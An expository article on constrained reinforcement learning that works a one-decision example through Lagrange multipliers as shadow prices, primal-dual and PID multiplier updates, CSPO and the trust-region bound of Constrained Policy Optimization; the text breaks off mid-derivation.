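# Constrained policy optimization without learned multipliers: how primal methods work and whether they avoid putting a price on what they protect

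## Constraints, multipliers and prices

In constrained reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task by trial and error and must keep some measured harm below a limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit. An agent, such as a robot's controller, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy, often a neural network, so that it collects more reward.

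A single reward is awkward when a task has a second concern. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that may damage itself or the plant around it, or hurt people nearby, while it learns to assemble a new product by trial and error. The designer could subtract points from the reward for each injury, but would then have to decide how many points an injury is worth. With a constraint, the designer measures injuries on their own scale and sets a limit on them. The usual training method turns that limit back into a number of points per injury, which it adjusts as it runs. Other methods store no such number, but to judge whether they avoid putting a price on what they protect, one needs to know what the price is and where it comes from.

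### The constrained problem

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. Training tries to raise the expected discounted sum

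$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the expectation is an average over the runs that can occur when the agent follows the policy $\pi$.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each step and a limit $d$. The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ is the same discounted sum with the cost in place of the reward, and the problem becomes

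$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it stays within every limit. Achiam and colleagues take this definition from Eitan Altman's 1999 book, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning. In one of Achiam and colleagues' test tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is outside a safe region that is too small to hold the circle.

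The limit applies to an average over many runs. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish it from limits that must hold at every moment, such as the maximum torque on a robot's joint, which designers often enforce with separate mechanisms. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, then $J_C$ is the probability of failure, ignoring discounting, and a limit of 0.01 allows one failure per hundred runs on average. A CMDP with a limit above zero therefore allows some harm. It limits the average total but doesn't restrict where in the agent's behavior the harm occurs.

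One small example illustrates all the methods. It has one state and one decision, so discounting doesn't matter. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the risky action has reward 10 and cost 4. A policy is a single number $p$ between 0 and 1, the probability of taking the risky action. The expected reward is $10p$, the expected cost is $4p$, and the limit on expected cost is 1.

Without the limit, the best policy is $p = 1$, with reward 10 and cost 4. With the limit, $4p \le 1$, so the best policy is $p = 0.25$, with reward 2.5. The constraint is binding, meaning that the best policy meets it exactly and a looser limit would allow more reward. The best policy also has to randomize, because always playing safe earns nothing and always taking the risk incurs four times the permitted cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that works through a similar one-number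 problem, explains that an ordinary finite MDP always has a best policy that never randomizes, whereas a CMDP with $n$ constraints may need to randomize, though in at most $n$ states.

### The Lagrangian and the shadow price

The classical way to handle a constraint is to move it into the objective with a weight. The weight is the multiplier $\lambda$, a number of at least zero in units of reward per unit of cost, and the combined objective is the Lagrangian:

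$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, maximizing the Lagrangian over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost of the step. In the example, $L(p, \lambda) = 10p - \lambda(4p - 1)$, and the best $p$ depends only on the penalized reward of the risky action, $10 - 4\lambda$.

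| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Penalized reward of the risky action | Best $p$ for that $\lambda$ | Largest value of $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 0 | any | 2.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −6 | 0 | 4 |

No entry in the last column is below 2.5, the best reward that the limit allows. In every CMDP, each multiplier gives an upper bound on the best feasible reward. For a feasible policy, the bracket in the Lagrangian is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least as large as the reward, and maximizing over all policies can only raise it. The optimal multiplier, $\lambda^*$, gives the lowest bound. In the example, that bound equals the best feasible reward, 2.5. This equality is called strong duality.

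Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list four conditions, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions, that an optimal solution and its multiplier satisfy together when strong duality holds. For a CMDP with one cost they come to this:

- The policy respects the limit. At $p = 0.25$ the cost is exactly 1.
- The multiplier is not negative. More harm never counts as a benefit.
- The product $\lambda(J_C - d)$ is zero. This is complementary slackness: a limit with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, and a positive multiplier occurs only where the policy sits right at its limit.
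- No small change of policy improves the Lagrangian. In the example this means $10 - 4\lambda = 0$, so $\lambda = 2.5$.

The last condition carries most of the meaning. At the best policy, any small change that gains reward also adds cost, and the ratio between the gain and the added cost is the multiplier. Here the ratio is 10 to 4. Complementary slackness is easiest to see by changing the limit to 5. The risky action costs only 4, so the agent can take it every time without reaching the limit, and the multiplier drops to zero. (What stops $p$ from rising further is then the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1.)

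Loosening the original limit from 1 to 1.1 raises the best $p$ to 0.275 and the best reward to 2.75. The extra 0.1 of permitted cost adds 0.25 of reward, or 2.5 per unit, which is again the optimal multiplier. Economists call this rate a shadow price. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain the name with a firm that makes several goods from limited inputs. The multiplier on an input is what one more unit of it would be worth to the firm, regardless of its market price.

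The agreement between the two numbers follows from the upper bounds. Write $v(d)$ for the best reward under limit $d$, and suppose the limit changes by $u$. The old multiplier $\lambda^*$ still gives a valid bound for the new problem, and that bound works out to

$$v(d + u) \le v(d) + \lambda^* u.$$

A straight line with slope $\lambda^*$ therefore touches the curve of best rewards at the current limit and lies on or above it everywhere else. If the curve is smooth at that point, its slope there is $\lambda^*$. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out that a large multiplier means tightening the limit will lower the best reward a lot, and a small one means loosening it will gain little, but a large multiplier does not guarantee a large gain from loosening.

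The example shows why. The best reward is $2.5d$ up to $d = 4$ and stays at 10 after that. At this corner, tightening the limit loses 2.5 per unit and loosening it gains nothing, so every multiplier between 0 and 2.5 is optimal. There is a single shadow price only where the optimal multiplier is unique, as it is at the example's limit of 1. In larger problems the price also varies with the limit. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) relies on the curve of best rewards being concave. This means that the price never rises as the limit loosens, so the first units of permitted harm add at least as much reward as later ones.

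Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as the "price" of violating a constraint. The phrase is common but slightly off, because the constrained problem doesn't allow violations at all. The multiplier of 2.5 is the rate at which the agent's reward would rise if the limit were raised slightly above 1. It depends on the 10 and the 4 in the environment and on where the limit is set. If the risky action's reward were 20, the multiplier would be 5, although the harm would be no worse. Still, once an algorithm trains a policy on the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$, the multiplier does act as a price, because any action whose reward is at least $\lambda c$ is worth taking.

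### Why a best policy comes with a price

The theory works in the example, as expected, because both reward and cost are linear in $p$. General CMDPs look harder because, as Ding and colleagues stress, the expected reward is not a concave function of the policy and the set of feasible policies is not convex. Strong duality can fail in such nonconvex problems.

A change of variables rescues it. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) sets out the standard construction, which describes a policy by how often it visits each pair of state and action:

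$$q(s,a) = P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \cdots,$$

where $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. With these discounted frequencies as the unknowns, the expected reward is $\sum q(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the expected cost is $\sum q(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, both linear. Not every table of numbers is a possible set of frequencies. The visits to a state have to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere, but that requirement is linear too. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is thus a linear program, the best-behaved kind of optimization problem, and dividing $q(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives back a policy. In the example the two frequencies are simply $p$ and $1 - p$.

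For linear programs, the theory of multipliers needs almost no assumptions. If any feasible policy exists, strong duality holds and the best policy has multipliers that satisfy the KKT conditions together with it. Many results about constrained learning also assume strict feasibility (Slater's condition), meaning that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) notes that linear programming duality does not depend on Slater's condition.

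Strict feasibility adds a ceiling on the price. Suppose a cautious policy $\bar\pi$ keeps the cost at least $\xi$ below the limit, and write $\pi^*$ for the best policy. Ding and colleagues prove that

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

If the price were any higher, the cautious policy would have a higher Lagrangian value than the best policy, which cannot happen at an optimal multiplier. In the example, always playing safe earns 0 and leaves a slack of 1, so the ceiling is $2.5/1 = 2.5$, which equals the true price. Taking the risk a tenth of the time gives the same ceiling, $(2.5 - 1)/0.6 = 2.5$.

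If the limit is zero, however, the optimal multipliers have no upper bound. Only $p = 0$ is then feasible, no policy lies strictly inside the limit, and every multiplier of 2.5 or more is optimal. The same happens in any finite CMDP with nonnegative costs and a limit of zero. An absolute ban still has supporting prices, but there is no highest one, and the problem does not determine which to choose.

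These results apply to finite problems where the full set of policies is available. A neural network can represent only some policies, and in that case the convergence guarantees of Ding and colleagues hold only to within an error that reflects what the network cannot represent. The exact match between multiplier and shadow price is best treated as a property of the problem that practical algorithms approximate to varying degrees.

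Even a correct price does not determine what an agent should do. At $\lambda = 2.5$ the risky action has a penalized reward of zero, the same as the safe one, so every $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally good. At any other multiplier, the best $p$ is either 0 or 1. No weight singles out $p = 0.25$; that requires the constraint's limit. The 2020 blog post calls the belief that a weight is enough the "scalarization fallacy". *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also gives a simple problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards induces the policy that the constraints require.

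Something similar happened in practice when Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on the circle task with a fixed penalty. A weight of 1 produced policies that pursued reward and incurred massive costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. A constraint therefore contains more information than its price. That is a reason for anyone who dislikes prices to prefer constraints, but a constraint still has a price.

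### Why anyone would object to a price

Some people hold that certain goods are not for exchange, and that anyone who sets a rate for them misunderstands what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. The usual response is indignation, which Raz thinks is apt because refusing to measure companionship against money is part of being capable of companionship. Many would say the same of bodily safety. Ruth Chang disputes Raz's argument in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, but the intuition behind it is widespread. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies to AI a related idea from Isaiah Berlin, that if values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure, no set of weights between them is the correct one.

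To someone with this view, a learned exchange rate looks like a misdescription. Suppose the training log of the factory robot shows a multiplier of 2.5 units of assembly reward per unit of injury. The engineer can reply that the multiplier measures how much output is lost to the safety limit, not what an injury is worth. That is true of the shadow price, but the algorithm also uses the multiplier to train the policy. It subtracts 2.5 from the reward for each unit of injury, so under the reward the policy trains on, enough output does make up for an injury. The complaint is therefore stronger against the multiplier as a training signal than as a measurement, and a method that never trains on such a signal might seem to avoid it.

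### Learned multipliers, primal methods and implied prices

A learned multiplier is one that an algorithm stores between updates, raising it when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. Methods that train a policy and a learned multiplier together are called Lagrangian or primal-dual methods. A primal method updates only the policy and carries no multiplier from one update to the next. Some primal methods confine each update to a small region and solve a constrained problem inside it, and others take a step for reward and then move the policy back to the allowed set. Others add a barrier or a fixed penalty to the objective, or alternate between steps that raise reward and steps that cut cost.

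A primal method can use a multiplier without storing one. Achiam and colleagues write that their method, the best known of the primal ones, computes its multipliers "from scratch at each update", and elsewhere that it "automatically picks penalty coefficients". An implied price is the exchange rate between reward and cost that one can compute from a primal method's updates or settings, whether or not the method reports it. If an update moves the policy along the reward gradient minus $\nu$ times the cost gradient, then $\nu$ is the implied price of that update. In the example, the reward gradient is 10 and the cost gradient is 4, so an update with $\nu = 1$ raises $p$, one with $\nu = 4$ lowers it, and one with $\nu = 2.5$ leaves it unchanged.

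A primal method avoids learning a multiplier, but it cannot remove the price from the problem, because the linear program implies that the best policy of a finite CMDP has supporting multipliers however it is found. The method might still keep the price out of training, if its updates could reach $p = 0.25$ without ever weighing reward against cost. We therefore need to check, for each method, whether its updates or settings contain an exchange rate, and how close that rate is to 2.5.

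## How a learned multiplier is trained, and how it misbehaves

A Lagrangian method does not start with the shadow price. It starts with a guess and corrects it from the measured cost. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The algorithm changes the policy so as to raise $J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$, holding the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed.
2. It runs the policy and measures the violation, $J_C(\pi) - d$, which is negative if there is room to spare.
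3. It multiplies the violation by a step size $\eta$, adds the result to the multiplier, and replaces any negative total with zero.

In symbols, the third step is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr).$$

The rule searches for the multiplier that gives the lowest upper bound on the best feasible reward. When the policy is the best response to the current multiplier, the slope of the bound is minus the violation, so step 3 moves downhill. The reward does not appear in step 3 and affects the multiplier only through the cost of the policy that step 1 produces.

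### The example, round by round

In the example, the risky action has reward 10 and cost 4, the limit is 1, and the optimal multiplier is 2.5. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and in step 1 the policy jumps to the best $p$ for the current multiplier, choosing the safe action in a tie.

| Round | Multiplier before | $p$ | Cost | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.3 |
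| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |
| … | … | 1 | 4 | … |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 13 | 2.4 | 1 | 4 | 2.7 |

For the first nine rounds, the agent takes the risk every time, at four times the permitted cost. Rounds 10 to 13 then repeat forever. In each cycle, the multiplier oscillates around 2.5, and the agent plays safe three times and takes the risk once. The average $p$ over a cycle is therefore exactly 0.25, although no policy in the run has $p = 0.25$.

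The average has to come out right. As long as the clipping at zero doesn't come into play, the multiplier is its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of all violations so far. Turned around, this gives the average violation over $n$ rounds:

$$\text{average violation} = \frac{\lambda_n - \lambda_0}{\eta\, n}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. In the example, the average $p$ is 0.31 after 100 rounds and 0.256 after 1,000. An engineer could deploy this average by keeping all the old policies and picking one at random before each run. Some convergence results for primal-dual methods are about such averages. But training normally ends with one network, and here that network would either never take the risk or always take it.

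The step size in the same formula controls how quickly the multiplier changes. With $\eta = 0.01$, the agent takes the risk for 84 rounds before the multiplier passes 2.5. With $\eta = 1$, one round is enough, but the multiplier then swings between 2 and 5. A bad starting value also causes delay. If the multiplier starts at 5, with the original step size of 0.1, the agent earns nothing for 26 rounds. The multiplier falls more slowly than it rises because playing safe is 1 below the limit, while taking the risk is 3 above it.

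### Lag and overshoot

A neural network policy moves only a little toward the best response at each update, which adds a second delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the multiplier in control-engineering terms as an integral controller, meaning that its setting depends on the accumulated error. It keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. It therefore peaks when the cost gets back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaked. By then the policy no longer needs correction, but the cost keeps falling.

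The example shows how persistent this can be. Suppose $p$ changes gradually at the rate $10 - 4\lambda$, the slope of the Lagrangian, while the multiplier changes at the rate $\eta(4p - 1)$. Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = -16\,\eta\,(p - 0.25).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with no friction, so the policy swings back and forth through 0.25 and never settles. In other problems, curvature in the reward and the cost acts as friction, and enough of it makes the swings die out.

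Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the environments in Safety Gym, a suite of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They point out that convergence proofs have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies can violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

Raising the multiplier's step size made the oscillations smaller and eventually eliminated them, but the robots earned less reward. At a step size of 0.1, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and the policy had little chance to learn the task.

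### PID control

Their remedy keeps the integral and adds two terms from the standard proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current violation, $I$ is the running sum of violations (kept at zero or above), and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The three $K$ values are settings called gains. With $K_P = K_D = 0$ the formula reduces to the ordinary update. The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as a violation appears and drops to zero as soon as it ends, which damps the oscillations. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. Both terms are zero once the cost is steady at the limit, so the integral term alone sets the long-run multiplier, which is the same as under the ordinary update.

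On a simulated four-legged robot, proportional control gave combinations of high reward and low total violation that the ordinary update did not reach at any step size tested. In all four environments where the step size was varied, proportional control reduced violations over most of the step sizes.

Stooke and colleagues also address the multiplier's dependence on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the optimal multiplier becomes ten times larger and a step size that worked before is now too small. They rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 gives the two equal influence. In the example, the reward gradient has length 10 and the cost gradient has length 4, so the optimal multiplier is 1 after rescaling instead of 2.5. The exchange rate between reward and cost is still 2.5,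 but it is now the scaling factor times the multiplier, so someone who reads only the multiplier will miss it.

Later comparisons are less favorable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. In one task, where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, but the worst one percent of runs had higher costs with PID control.

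### How much the multiplier matters

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic measurements in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which they extended from four tasks to eight in March 2026. In four tasks a simple robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a simulated body runs under a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best fixed value with the ordinary update and with PID control, at two cost limits each. With ten random seeds per setting, this came to 2,480 training runs, all using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that restricts how far one update can move the policy.

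The best fixed multiplier, which they read off as the value where the cost curve crosses the limit, varied widely:

| Task | Limits compared | Multiplier at the tighter limit | Multiplier at the looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 4.67 | 2.31 |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 7.95 | 4.33 |
| Push | 10 and 25 | 2.24 | 0.73 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
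| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 1.28 | 0.61 |

These values use the rescaled units of Stooke and colleagues, so they are not shadow prices in reward per unit of cost. The multiplier is still higher at the tighter limit in every row, as the theory of shadow prices predicts. At a limit of 25, the right value for Button is about six times the right value for Push, which a designer could not tell from the descriptions of the two tasks.

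Automatic updates largely remove the need to guess the multiplier's value. In the first four tasks, the ordinary update matched the best fixed multiplier on two and beat it on the other two. In theory, no multiplier should do better than the optimal one. Spoor and colleagues attribute the better results to the path of learning, since a changing multiplier takes the network through different policies during training. A fixed multiplier can also fail badly. On Ant at a limit of 25, the best fixed value gave an average return of −2,602 with enormous variation between seeds, while the ordinary update gave 3,387 with almost no variation.

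Neither automatic method was consistently better. On Hopper, with a cost limit of 25, the ordinary update reached a return of 1,683 and a cost of 24.5, while PID control had a lower return and ended slightly over the limit. On Ant, the ordinary update ended over the limit, at 27.8, while PID control stayed under it with nearly the same return. Individual runs could violate the limit even where the average did not, and Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

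They conclude that PID control needs careful tuning, but their evidence comes from only one configuration, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains between 0.1 and 1 in their main experiments. A proportional term at least a thousand times weaker can't add much damping, so the result reflects the choice of gains more than what PID control can do.

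### A correction that acts only during violation

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, leave the multiplier's own update alone and change what the policy receives. Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) trains the policy with an effective multiplier,

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\, w\,[J_C - d]_+ , \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert^2},$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ means that a negative number counts as zero. The extra term exists only while the policy is over the limit. Its form comes from asking for the smallest change in the policy's parameters that would bring the cost back to the limit, if the cost were a straight line. The steeper the cost, the smaller the change needed, so $w$ shrinks as the gradient grows. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove.

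In the example the cost gradient is 4, so $w = 1/16$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a stored multiplier of 2.4, the ordinary method chooses $p = 1$, at a cost of 4. CSPO's objective is optimized at $p = 0.65$, at a cost of 2.6. The violation of 1.6 adds $1.6/16 = 0.1$ to the stored multiplier, which makes up its shortfall and brings the effective price to exactly 2.5.

Even the largest possible violation in the example, 3, adds less than 0.19, so a multiplier that starts at zero still needs several rounds to climb. The formula adjusts for the steepness of the cost but not for the size of the reward, so under Belouadah and colleagues' guarantee, a step is certain to reduce the violation only when the violation exceeds a threshold that rises with the reward gradient.

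CSPO's extra term is zero for every feasible policy, so it doesn't change the KKT solutions of the original problem. CSPO is still a primal-dual method, and it adjusts the stored multiplier by the usual rule after each round of policy updates.

In the experiments, CSPO returned to the limit faster than PPO with an ordinary multiplier on all nine tasks. On a navigation task, PointGoal, violations lasted 3.1 training epochs on average with CSPO, against 7.1 with the ordinary multiplier and 6.5 with PID control. On Hopper the figures were 2.3, 20.7 and 9.5. An older method that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian recovered faster than CSPO on three of the running tasks. CSPO was also less sensitive to the starting multiplier. Values from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar results, though 0.1 left the policy too cautious. CSPO adds a setting to tune, $\alpha$, which Belouadah and colleagues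 set to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running.

### When the environment changes slowly

All of these experiments kept the task the same throughout training. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, October 2026) examines what happens when the task drifts. Its motivating example is an agent that bids for online advertising and must spend a set budget over the day, while traffic and competition change between night and evening. The multiplier is the shadow price of the budget.

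Some of the multiplier's movement is then correct, because its correct value is changing. In Baelde's simplified model, when the constraint level slowly rises and falls, the multiplier swings, and no step size removes that swing.

A different kind of drift is more dangerous. Baelde read the code of three widely used implementations and found that the policy and the multiplier receive different cost signals. The policy learns from a cost critic, a network trained on recent data to predict future cost, while the multiplier's update uses the raw average cost of recent episodes. The algorithm therefore sets the multiplier using one measure of cost and applies it to another. The two measures roughly agree in a stable environment, but if the cost of the risky action drifts up and down, the raw average follows at once and the critic lags behind.

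That mismatch can amplify the oscillation, much as someone on a swing goes higher by shifting their weight twice per cycle. In the model, the oscillation grows when the mismatch varies at about twice the natural frequency of the policy and multiplier, and by enough to overcome the friction. The variation needed depends on the step sizes. With equal step sizes, the system tolerates almost any mismatch that is physically possible, but with a multiplier step size 100 times the policy's, it tolerates a variation of only about 18 percent. The default ratios in the three implementations are between 117 and 167, although these overstate the difference because the policy takes many steps for each multiplier step. The usual convergence theory assumes instead that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy.

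Baelde tested the prediction on a small learning agent with a single decision per episode, whose cost per unit of action varied by 40 percent either way. At a step-size ratio of 100, the multiplier locked into the predicted oscillation in 29 of 50 runs. When he gave the critic the current phase of the cycle, so that both updates reflected the same cost, it locked in none of 75 runs. PID control did much better than he had predicted, with 2 of 50 runs locked. He attributes the difference to clipping the multiplier at zero, which his linear theory leaves out.

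The damage in this test was modest. The average cost stayed within the limit, and the reward fell from 0.248 to 0.227. The theory covers only small movements around a solution where the constraint is binding. The test agent used plain gradient steps, while most deep learning systems use optimizers that adapt their step sizes. The theory also seems to conflict with Stooke and colleagues' finding that a faster multiplier oscillates less, which Baelde leaves as an open question.

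His main recommendation is to use the same cost estimate for both updates. The simplest way is to update the multiplier from the critic's prediction instead of the raw average. If the critic is biased, the true cost will then settle away from the limit by the amount of the bias, but an engineer can measure that gap using the raw cost and shift the limit to compensate.

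## Trust-region methods: Constrained Policy Optimization

The lag and overshoot of a Lagrangian method come from its stored multiplier, which takes many updates to catch up with the policy. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, stores no multiplier. Ideally, each update would move from the current policy $\pi_k$ to the solution of a small constrained problem:

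$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d \ \text{ and } \ D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between two policies, and $\delta$ is the maximum distance one update may move the policy. The policies within that distance of the current one form the trust region. If every update solved this problem exactly, every policy produced during training would satisfy the limit, not just the final one.

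The cost condition is the difficult part, because the algorithm has data only from running $\pi_k$ but must predict the cost of policies that have never run. Most of the theory behind CPO concerns how accurate that prediction can be.

### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, which is the extra cost expected from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. In the running example, a policy that takes the risk with probability $p = 0.25$ has an expected cost of 1. The risky action costs 4, so its cost advantage is 3. The safe action costs 0, so its cost advantage is −1. If $p$ rises to 0.3, the average advantage is $0.3 \times 3 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.2$, which matches the actual rise in expected cost from 1 to 1.2.

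For a problem with many states, a known identity extends this calculation:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\rho_{\pi'}$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy $\pi'$ spends in each state. Nobody knows that share before running $\pi'$. CPO uses the old policy's share, $\rho_\pi$, in its place, and the result is the surrogate cost. The surrogate reward has the same form, with reward advantages.

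The substitution ignores the fact that a changed policy ends up in different places. Achiam and colleagues limit the resulting error in two steps. The error cannot exceed the difference between the two policies' visits to states, multiplied by $\epsilon_C$, the largest average cost advantage (in absolute value) that the new policy has in any state. The difference in visits, in turn, is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between the policies, which is half the sum of the changes in action probabilities. Together these give

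$$J_C(\pi') \le J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\bigl[D_{TV}\bigr].$$

The first two terms are the prediction, and the last term is the most it can underestimate the true value. A matching inequality gives a lower bound on the reward.

CPO measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over states. A KL divergence of $\delta$ allows an average total variation distance of at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. So if an update keeps the surrogate cost within the limit and the KL divergence within $\delta$, the true cost satisfies

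$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

CPO guarantees this bound for every iterate. The possible excess doesn't build up over training, because the bound always starts from the limit $d$ rather than from the previous policy's cost.

### How much the guarantee is worth

Take a step size $\delta$ of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum expected cost advantage of 0.1. The possible excess is then

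$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140.$$

If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. The guarantee therefore permits an excess larger than the total cost of a policy that does harm at every step. An advantage of 0.1 is not an extreme assumption, since expected future costs can be anywhere between 0 and 100. Achiam and colleagues used the same step size in their experiments but a discount factor of 0.995, which raises the excess to about 563, while the largest possible cost is 200.

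The bound is large because its denominator contains the square of $1-\gamma$. A small change in behavior can send the agent somewhere new, where it may stay for the whole effective length of the run, and the bound allows for the worst case at both stages.

Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that guarantees the true cost stays within the limit, by adding the possible error to the predicted cost. With the numbers above, if the step left the predicted cost unchanged, a policy whose cost is 1 below the limit could move by a KL divergence of only about 0.0000005, some 20,000 times less than 0.01. ($\epsilon_C$ also shrinks as the policies get closer, so the true figure is less extreme.) They judged such steps too small for practical use, so CPO as people run it replaces the added error with the trust region, which allows larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee.

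A loose bound doesn't guarantee that violations will be small, although they may be, since the worst case may never arise. The case for CPO therefore has to rest on experiments.

### One update

A neural network policy has thousands of parameters or more, and even the surrogate problem is hard to solve exactly. CPO approximates it near the current parameters. Write $x$ for the change in the parameters, $g$ for the gradient of the surrogate reward, $b$ for the gradient of the surrogate cost, and $\Delta = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the current violation, which is negative if there is room to spare. The update then solves

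$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta + b^\top x \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

Reward and cost are now linear in the policy's parameters, and the trust region is an ellipsoid. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's action probabilities.

This problem has its own Lagrangian, with a multiplier $\nu$ for the cost limit and a second multiplier $\mu$ for the trust region. (Achiam and colleagues write the second one as $\lambda$.) For given multipliers, the best step is

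$$x = \frac{1}{\mu}\, H^{-1}\,(g - \nu b).$$

Substituting this step back into the Lagrangian leaves the dual problem, which has only two unknowns however large the network is:

$$\min_{\mu > 0,\ \nu \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{2\mu}\,(g - \nu b)^\top H^{-1} (g - \nu b) \;-\; \nu\Delta \;+\; \mu\delta.$$

A complete update then goes as follows:

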